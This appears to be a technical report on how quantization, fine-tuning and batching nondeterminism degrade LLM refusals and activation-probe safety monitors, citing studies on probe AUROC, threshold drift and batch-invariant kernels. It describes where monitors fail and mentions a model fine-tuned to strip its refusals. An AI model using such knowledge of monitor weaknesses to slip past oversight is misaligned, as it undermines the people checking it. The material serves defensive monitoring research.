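The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. To find the sensitive layers, a team quantizes one layer at a time and counts flips on at least 50 prompts. Comparing the two kinds of scale then usually takes 20 prompts. Protecting more layers isn't always better. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping two.

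Xu and colleagues report that the Qwen repair uses 7% more memory, but that figure matches the share of layers protected, 2 of 28. Each of those layers takes four times as much memory at 16 bits as at 4, so the whole cache should grow by about 21%. That is still a small increase for a repair that keeps nearly all the refusals.

For quantized weights, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes a similar idea. The method keeps the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and converts the rest to 4. It gives each weight a score:

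safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

A weight's sensitivity is its average squared gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error changes with that weight. β sets how much ordinary performance counts, and the team set it to 1. They estimated sensitivity from 128 examples per dataset, with the harmful requests serving as safety-aware calibration data. They added a similar score for fairness and ranked the weights by the sum.

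In the main experiment, 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest were at 4 bits. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the model needs nearly three times as much memory as a plain 4-bit version. The table shows the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
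| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

These gains are suspiciously large. Protecting weights brings them closer to the original model's, which does not explain why the repaired model did so much better than the original in Korean and Arabic. It may have started refusing more requests of every kind in those languages. The team found no loss on a general test of helpfulness, but only a test with harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would show whether this happened. Protecting 20% of the weights, for an average of 6.4 bits per weight, still lowered the attack success rate on one English set from 6.1% to 4.8%, but it also lowered the score on the multiple-choice safety test by 2.7 points.

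Patching instead retrains the quantized model. For Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues use the original model to help build safety examples, then train the quantized model to prefer the safer answers. They change only the weights that seem most important for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. They report that this restores safety to about the original model's level.

The critical-weight protection paper compared its method of choosing weights with Q-resafe's, without the retraining. With 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights protected, Q-resafe's method gave a lower attack success rate on one set of English requests (3.4% against 4.8%) and a higher one on another (9.3% against 6.7%), so neither method is clearly better for refusals.

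## Do monitors that read a model's activations survive quantization?

Quantizing a model usually leaves an activation probe's ranking of inputs almost intact, while fine-tuning the model often damages it. It is less clear whether the probe's original threshold still works after quantization, because most studies report only AUROC. Probes are popular because they reuse activations the model already computes, so they need much less compute than a separate guard model. Khatri notes that some probes already run in production as misuse monitors.

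### How a linear probe works

Most activation probes are linear. To build one, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers for each prompt. The developer then fits one weight for each number, plus a constant b, so that the score

s = w · h + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change.

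A probe works only with the model that supplied its training activations, because another model can carry the same information in different activations. Suppose a model had only two activations, with harmful prompts at (2, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A probe could flag any prompt whose first activation is above 1. If someone swapped the two activations throughout the network and rearranged the weights to match, the model would write the same text. But harmful prompts would now lie at (0, 2), so the probe would miss them.

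Models trained separately can differ in this way even if they have the same shape. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. In the main tests, the probes did no better than chance. A quantized model is a much easier case because its weights are rounded copies of the original's. If rounding changes the activations by d, the probe's score changes only by w · d.

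### Quantization compared with fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 updates to Qwen and nine to Gemma. Duan used four kinds of probe to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts), and prompts that were unsafe rather than merely worded like unsafe ones. Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, on different parts of the data.

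Five of the updates quantized the model and seven fine-tuned it. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. "Merged" LoRA then adds those matrices into the weights. QLoRA trains the matrices on top of a 4-bit model. Three of the quantized formats were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

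| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int8 or nf4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 quantized combinations (1.9%) lost 0.05 or more. Duan attributes the contrast with fine-tuning to the fact that post-training quantization is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs. This tends to preserve the activations too, while fine-tuning can change them freely.

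The 840 combinations come from only seven quantized models, so they amount to fewer than 840 independent tests, and another model could do worse. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the test on two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, linear probes lost at most 0.3 AUROC points (one point is 0.01) after quantization, but in the 3-billion-parameter model they lost 2.3 points in int8 and 3.6 in nf4. These are averages over six layers, and most of the loss in the smaller model came from one layer. If that layer accounted for all of the loss, its probe lost about 22 points in nf4, which would be a serious failure for a team that relied on that probe alone.

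Two other checks found little damage at 4 bits. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained models with help from a lie detector and compared runs that used 4-bit and bf16 base models. The detector's AUROC was about the same in both formats, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Because the study compared complete runs, it is better evidence that a 4-bit model still carries the signal than that a detector trained before quantization would still work afterward.

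Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts directly. The tool uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the two groups' average activations and computes

separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / standard deviation within the groups

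along that direction. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits lowered the separation from 5.67 to 5.42, or 4.4%, the largest drift across three such tests. This is a single model, and the choice of prompts matters more than the quantization did. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the original model ran from 4.03 to 10.30. The tool also checks whole models for tampering and doesn't judge individual prompts, so its result says nothing about verdict flips.

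### Is fine-tuning a 4-bit model worse?

QLoRA did the most damage in Duan's benchmark, although nf4 quantization alone did very little. The median loss was 0.057 for QLoRA, compared with 0.037 for LoRA and about 0.002 for int8 and nf4 together, so adding the separate effects doesn't explain QLoRA's loss. Duan suggests that the 4-bit base is harmless until fine-tuning moves its activations.

A simpler explanation is that the LoRA and QLoRA models were trained for different purposes. The LoRA results average over three kinds of training: general instructions, safety, and removing personal information. The QLoRA results cover only safety training. Duan found elsewhere that probes for harmful prompts degraded mainly because of safety training, which may be why the QLoRA results look worse.

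Bakker and Louizos made the fairer comparison, using the same refusal training for LoRA and QLoRA. On Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes lost 8.0 to 9.7 points after LoRA and 9.3 to 9.8 after QLoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B, they lost 5.1 to 8.1 points after LoRA and 4.8 to 5.8 after QLoRA. QLoRA was worse in two of the four comparisons and better in two. A team should therefore expect fine-tuning in either format to reduce probe performance, and has no strong reason to expect a larger drop with a 4-bit base.

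### Realigning a probe without labels

A probe that fails after fine-tuning can often be repaired, because the information it needs is still there. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. But retraining needs labelled prompts, so Duan also tried a repair that needs none:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
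2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation list into the old one as closely as possible.
3. During use, multiply the new model's activations by A and give the result to the old probe.

In the two-activation example, A would swap the numbers back. The old model has to be available for the first step, but not afterwards.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment worked for all of them. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, but the actual results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. As a control, Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts, and the probes got much worse.

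### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Duan's results don't show how many harmless prompts a probe would flag after quantization. Duan measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but for each kind of probe reports only the combined result for all 12 updates. The median loss in recall was 10.0 percentage points for harmful prompts, 11.7 for high-stakes situations, 6.7 for personal information and 3.3 for truly unsafe prompts. Two-thirds of those results involve fine-tuning, so quantization's part in the losses is unknown.

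The measure is also coarse. Each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one or two, and the recall depends on a few unusually high scores. Recall at 1% is usually calculated with a new threshold for each version of the model, while a deployed monitor keeps the old one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it the same when they replaced the model with another public version. None of their 16 updates was a quantization. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of these probes.

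A uniform shift in scores can produce such a result without changing AUROC. If scores on harmless inputs follow a normal distribution, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share above the threshold from 1% to 15%. Duan's median AUROC losses after quantization, 0.002 to 0.006, are about as small as the changes that Shire and Kim saw, so they can't show whether quantization shifts scores as much as a new model version does.

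Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of realignment matrix on 27 cases. With a matrix fitted by regression, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27. With a matrix restricted to rotations, it was off by that much in 13. A likely reason is that regression pulls the activations toward their average, which narrows the spread of scores and changes how many pass a fixed threshold.

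### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos designed a probe that depends less on individual activations. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference prompts, called anchors. A linear probe then reads these angles. Their "global" version first joins the activations from several layers into one list. The table shows the change in AUROC points after quantization.

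| Model and format | Linear probe | Anchored, single layers | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, nf4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, int8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, nf4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, int8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The global version lost almost no performance, but the angles may not be the reason. Anchored probes that read a single layer did about as badly as ordinary ones, so joining the layers probably explains most of the robustness. One damaged layer matters less if five others supply the same information. An ordinary linear probe on all six layers would test this, but the quantization results don't include one.

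In theory, angles are also useful because they stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. That advantage can't explain these results, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. When they recomputed the anchors after fine-tuning, the global probes sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

The global version also degraded less than linear probes after refusal training. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it lost 3.3 to 4.2 points, compared with 8.0 to 9.8 for linear probes. On the larger model, it lost 0.1 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 8.1. All of these figures are AUROC, so, like Duan's, they don't measure performance at a fixed threshold.

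### Stable probes reading unstable text

Khatri counted individual verdicts, but under a milder change in which the weights kept their full 16 or 32 bits and only the number format and batch size varied (batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers). The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in fp32, bf16 and fp16, with batches of 4, 8 and 16, and excluded Gemma's failed fp16 runs. Its 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or not, or text messages as spam or not. They read either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th token of the model's response.

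Khatri counted flips by running the same probe on the activations from two runs. "Same text" in the table means the two runs produced the same token at every position Khatri checked.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that flip | Flips, same text | Flips, different text | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
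| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

On prompts, about one monitor verdict in 1,300 flipped. By the 20th generated token, one in 36 did, but nearly all of the increase came from comparisons in which the two runs had written different text. These made up about a fifth of the comparisons and accounted for about 96% of the flips.

Rounding has little effect on the probe's output because little of the error lies along the probe's weight vector. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved Llama's activations by about 1.3% of their length. If that error pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the part along the weight vector would typically be 1/64 of it, or 0.02% of the activations' length. The true figure is probably higher, since Khatri found more noise in the directions where activations vary most. Even so, the error along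 the weight vector was small compared with most inputs' distance from the probe's boundary.

The model's choice of the next token is more sensitive to small numerical changes than a probe's verdict. The model picks the token with the highest of more than 100,000 scores, and the top two scores are often nearly tied. The same change of batch size flipped 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on prompts but changed 2.1% of the models' first tokens, 15 times the rate. A different token then changes the input to every later step, so differences accumulate.

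| What differs between the runs | Flips on prompts | Different token at position 20 | Flips at position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.02% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.14% | 25.1% | 3.6% |
| fp32 against bf16 | 0.12% | 31.7% | 4.4% |

Once the text differed, 13% to 16% of verdicts flipped, whatever had caused the difference. The format mainly determined how often the text changed.

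Whether such a flip is an error depends on what the monitor is meant to judge. Khatri's labels describe the prompt, so a review is positive or negative regardless of what the model writes next. If two verdicts on the same review conflict, at least one is wrong. A monitor that judges the model's answer, however, should sometimes give different verdicts when the answers differ. A team that wants a stable verdict on the prompt can avoid most flips by having the monitor read the activations at the prompt's last token.

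Accuracy doesn't show most of this movement because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The change in accuracy understated the flips about twofold on prompts and ninefold at the 20th token.

These were easy tests for a probe. Both tasks have only two classes, and some of the spam probes were more than 99% accurate, whereas a safety probe often has to classify less obvious cases at a stricter threshold. Production servers may also use batches much larger than 16, which can cause them to run different code. Above all, Khatri didn't quantize any weights. Duan did, but reports only AUROC for the effect of quantization alone, so neither study shows how many verdicts flip when a probe is moved to a 4-bit model.

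### Monitors that look up the nearest examples

Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, come closer to that measurement. They quantized Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model that turns text into lists of numbers for search, to 4 bits and tested two ways of reading its output. Quantization changed 8.6% of a linear probe's answers, averaged over three datasets, and 41.2% of the results of a search for the most similar stored item.

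The first figure is about 60 times the flip rate Khatri found on prompts when the batch size changed in bf16. It may overstate the risk for a safety probe on a large language model, because the model tested has only 0.6 billion parameters and the team used the simplest form of rounding. But it is a good reason not to apply Khatri's flip rates to quantized weights.

The second figure matters for nearest-neighbour monitors, which store the activations of labelled examples and give a new input the label of the closest one, or the majority label among the closest few. Suppose the nearest harmful example is at a distance of 1.00 and the nearest harmless one is at 1.01. An error of just over 0.005 in each distance, in opposite directions, would reverse their order and change the label from harmful to harmless.

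Quantization is less likely to change the result of a linear classifier than of a search for the closest stored example, because training pushes the classes apart, while nothing pushes the closest example away from the second closest. Under the margin rule, the top result is guaranteed to stay the same only if its lead is at least twice the largest rounding error in a score. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 85.8% of classification inputs had such a lead, compared with 3.5% of searches. Better quantization methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, reduced the number of changed results but still left most searches without a large enough lead.

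Khatri found the same weakness without quantization. For each prompt, the study compared the ten nearest neighbours in two runs and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number that appeared in either list. Changing the batch size gave an average overlap of 0.99 in fp16 and 0.95 in bf16. Replacing one of the ten neighbours gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.95 could mean that about a quarter of the prompts had one neighbour replaced. By the 20th generated token, the overlap in bf16 had fallen to about 0.45, mostly because the two runs had generated different text.

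Neither study counted how often a monitor's verdict flipped. Verdicts should flip less often than neighbours change, because a new neighbour often has the same label as the one it replaces. Using more neighbours helps a little. On prompts in bf16, the overlap was 94.2% for the five nearest neighbours and 95.9% for the fifty nearest. Each replacement also matters less when more neighbours vote.

Zhou and colleagues suggest rerunning close calls on the original full-precision model. For classifiers, rerunning the quarter of inputs with the smallest margins recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantization. The method is of little use for nearest-neighbour search, because 94% to 100% of searches are close calls. It also requires keeping the full-precision model, which may not fit on a phone.

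### Why refusals can fail while probes hold

Duan's probes performed almost as well at 4 bits, yet Kadadekar found 4-bit models that had lost most of their refusals. The two studies largely tested different models. Duan tested Qwen2.5-7B, whose AWQ and GPTQ versions seem to have passed Kadadekar's test, but not Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusals fell the most.

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a set of harmful medical requests fell by 17.8% at 4 bits. The model still kept its accuracy on one of the medical exams better than any other model in that study.

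A model can also recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Prosvirnin and colleagues distinguish models that keep both recognition and refusal, models that keep only recognition, and models that lose recognition. They cite earlier work in which jailbreaks suppressed a model's refusal signal but left its internal representation of harm in place. Messenger found an example in DarkIdol, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Its separation between harmful and harmless prompts was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning caused this, and nobody has shown that quantization does the same, but the example shows that a probe can still work on a model that rarely refuses.

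Part of the contrast may arise because a refusal rate counts decisions, while AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. If quantization halved both the distance between harmful and harmless prompts and the spread within each group, AUROC would stay the same, but the model might refuse less and a probe with a fixed threshold might miss more harmful prompts. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models that supports this concern. Under one form of pruning, a probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold, and its AUROC did not reliably indicate whether the model still refused.

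To find out, researchers can give one quantized model a set of harmful requests and record whether the model refuses each one and whether the probe flags it at the threshold set before quantization. If the probe still flags requests that the model has stopped refusing, an operator can use it to block them. If the probe misses those requests too, it can't make up for the lost refusals.

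## Why can the same monitor give different verdicts on different runs?

A monitor that uses a neural network can change its verdict because the server was busier the second time. Even with the same weights, input and settings, the software may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and rounding makes the results differ slightly. This changes a verdict only if the score was close to the threshold, or the model's choice between two tokens was nearly a tie. Moving the monitor to a different model of graphics processor (GPU) usually changes the results more than a busier server does.

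### From a busier server to a different word

A common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, so its sums come out differently each time. A test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, contradicts this. A GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and produced exactly the same bits every time. The operations that a language model needs to produce text are nearly always repeatable in this sense. What varies is the batch:

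1. The server groups waiting requests into a batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it.
2. The software picks a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the chip, to suit that size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results.
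3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which can change the last bits of the result.
4. These differences pass through the network's layers and shift the logits slightly.
5. If the two best tokens were nearly tied, the other one may win. The model then continues from a different text.

In bf16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. A single core adding 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right therefore ends at 1. If two cores share the work, one adds 1 + 0.003 and gets 1, while the other adds 0.003 + 0.003 and gets 0.006. Their total of 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Real kernels usually keep running sums in more bits than this, so their differences are smaller.

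A kernel is batch-invariant if an input's result does not depend on how many other inputs it processes at the same time. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, even though they give identical results when rerun on the same batch. A user who sends the same prompt twice can't control the rest of the batch, so the server looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. They differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

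Such a switch can happen only when the top two options have nearly equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model running in fp16 processed fixed texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. Its highest-scoring next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing, so batching must have caused the changes.

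A rate of 0.19% is small for a guard model that writes one word. But if each token in a 500-token answer independently had that chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be about 61%. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is therefore more exposed to such changes than one that answers at once. Most flips in activation probes' verdicts under batching also came from changes in the text that the probe was reading.

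### Other GPUs, and more of them

Changing the GPU affects the arithmetic even if the batch stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes. Software libraries choose different kernels for different GPU models, and the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication, round in undocumented ways that vary between GPU generations.

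Some software chooses its kernels by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three GPU models, it chose the same kernel on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast. A server that repeats the search when it restarts could therefore give slightly different scores afterwards, even on the same machine.

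If a model is too large or too slow for one GPU, the software splits its sums among several and combines the partial results. With four GPUs, there are several ways to add the partial results, and the rounding can differ between them. This doesn't happen with two GPUs, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point.

Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect in June 2025. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU models, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Results were least stable for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition.

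| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| fp16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| fp32 | 0 | 0.12 |

The often-quoted 9% for accuracy on AIME'24 is a standard deviation across the configurations, not the gap between the best and the worst. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, accuracy hardly changed, although more than 90% of the bf16 responses differed in wording somewhere, compared with only 2.2% in fp32. Responses with different wording often reach the same final answer, and many monitor verdicts should also stay the same when the wording changes.

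Cooper and colleagues separated the variation between GPUs from the variation on a single GPU. They tested three models on four problem sets, using three types of GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). The table shows the range over the 12 combinations of model and problem set. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32.

| Method | Text differs between GPU models | Text differs between runs on one GPU |
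|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 31% to 100% of problems | 0% to 25% of comparisons |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% of problems | 0% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first column counts a problem if any two of the three GPU models disagree. Still, in every combination, the bf16 figure was higher across GPU models than on a single GPU.

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer in proportion to the error. Cooper and colleagues found that the two best logits differ by less than 0.1 in about 1% of token choices, and that for small gaps, the share of choices below a given gap is proportional to that gap. A typical change of GPU moved the gap by 0.063 in bf16. With LayerCast, switching between the A100 and the L40S moved it by 0.000018, about 3,500 times less, which implies roughly 3,500 times fewer flips per token. Some gaps are smaller still, so no level of precision eliminates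 flips altogether.

### Differences that are not rounding errors

Another request in the same batch can also change a monitor's input. Software stores a batch as a rectangular table, so it pads shorter texts to a common length. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and ran them under different serving settings. Changing the padded length altered about 10% of the predicted labels, more than any other setting they varied.

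All of these changes occurred in classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model. Their software added padding on the left and numbered each token by its place in the padded sequence, so extra padding gave every real token a later position. This changed the classifier's input, so higher precision could not correct the problem. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. Classifiers with padding on the right were unaffected, as was a newer Qwen3 model that had padding on the left but encoded positions differently.

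Integer quantization can also let one request affect another. If the software calculates one activation scale for the whole batch, an outlier in one user's text widens the rounding steps for everyone else's. Kasa and colleagues compared a fixed scale with one recalculated for each batch, with only one text in each batch. Switching between them changed 4 of 192 labels from one type of GPT-2 classifier and none from classifiers built on BERT, another older model. A fixed scale, or a separate one for each input, prevents one user's text from affecting another's in this way.

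Differences caused by a change of date can be mistaken for a hardware fault. Llama-3.2's chat template normally inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that runs on either side of midnight could differ on as many as 37.6% of problems when they would otherwise have matched, so they fixed the date before comparing GPUs.

### Scores that move while the text stays the same

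Comparing only the text that a model writes misses most of the numerical differences between runs. A model can write "unsafe" on both runs while the probability it assigns to that word crosses a threshold, just as it can when a guard model is quantized.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) measured these probabilities directly. The study ran each prompt 50 times in bf16 with different neighbours in the batch, using four models, four kinds of chip and batches of 2 to 16. It compared probabilities only up to the point where any run first produced a different token, so every comparison had the same preceding text.

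About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while about 1% varied by 5 points. The average variation is misleading because most candidate tokens had probabilities near 0, which left them little room to vary. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The variation was similar across all four models, all four chips, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

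The logits varied by about the same amount everywhere, but the conversion to a probability shrinks changes near 0 and 1. A logit change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 percentage points.

Verdicts may flip between runs as often at a threshold of 0.99 as at 0.5, or more often. A verdict can flip at either threshold only if the input's logit lies within 0.1 of the threshold's logit, so the number of flips depends on how many inputs fall in that band. The band around 0.99 is narrower on the probability scale, but a monitor that gives many confident scores may have more inputs inside it.

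No batch size guarantees consistent verdicts. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Their experiments differed, though. Fu and colleagues kept to one chip at a time, while Yuan and colleagues also compared different GPU models and counts.

Kasa and colleagues found the same hidden shifts in the scores of text classifiers. Changing only the batch shape altered no labels in fp32, but in bf16 it moved 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes in the most extreme case. In a two-class monitor, a shift that large is enough to raise a score from 0.30 to 0.87. The labels that changed were concentrated among inputs with small margins.

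### Refusals under batching

Whether a model refuses can depend on a close choice between two ways to begin its response, so batching might affect refusals more than other answers. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* by giving the same prompts to the same models under different batch conditions. Safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about bias. Capability prompts testing knowledge and reasoning served as a control. The models always chose the most likely next token.

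The initial test used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of up to 32. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed with batching, compared with 0.14% of capability labels, but most of this difference may have come from the scoring. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when the software failed to recognise a refusal because its wording had changed. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. The correction is approximate because Kadadekar was the only reviewer.

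A larger test with 15 models found no general bias against safety, as safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model, and the way developers had trained a model to be safe did not predict this rate. Across all models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. These figures come from automatic scoring, which had overstated the changes in the smaller test.

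The best predictor of label changes was how often a model's text changed at all under batching, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does. The predictor is still useful, because a team can count changed texts without judging whether any are harmful.

Kadadekar also kept the batch size at eight and changed what the neighbouring requests were about. This had no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected flip rate. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from safe to unsafe, an imbalance that merits a larger test because it is based on so few cases.

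To test the cause, Kadadekar's last experiment reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change, using the serving program vLLM on one H100. With standard kernels, 22 labels changed, but with batch-invariant kernels no labels changed and the text stayed the same word for word. This shows that on this system the flips came from the kernels' dependence on the batch. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals flip, because Kadadekar had chosen the prompts for their instability.

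Batching is therefore a much smaller risk than quantization, which removed most of the refusals from some small models, so Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first. At a rate of 0.16%, however, batching would still change about 1,600 decisions per million harmful requests.

### Ways to get the same result every time

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Calculating in fp32 makes verdict flips rare, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 and calculates in fp32, uses 34% less memory than full fp32.

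Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on the batch. For matrix multiplication, this can mean using one kernel for every batch size. Attention, the operation in which a token draws on earlier tokens, needs more care because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the part size at 256, so this sum is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

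Deterministic inference is slower. In the same article, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another serving program. At its release, SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and it guaranteed identical results on at most two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

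A further drawback is that every request in the batch has to use the slow kernels, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this with 11 simultaneous requests. When one of them required determinism, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911. It works as follows:

1. The server generates a stretch of text with the ordinary fast kernels.
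2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a check that always has the same size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the next one with the token from the check, and discards the rest.
4. It also replaces the stored keys and values, so that small errors don't carry over into later text.

The user sees only checked tokens. When every request was marked as deterministic, the server had to regenerate about 11% of the tokens in the worst of eight workloads.

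LLM-42 suits a guard model that takes its score from the first token of its answer. It processes the prompt in a repeatable way, and this step produces the first token, so the score needs no second check. An operator could mark only the monitor's requests as deterministic and leave the rest of the traffic at full speed.

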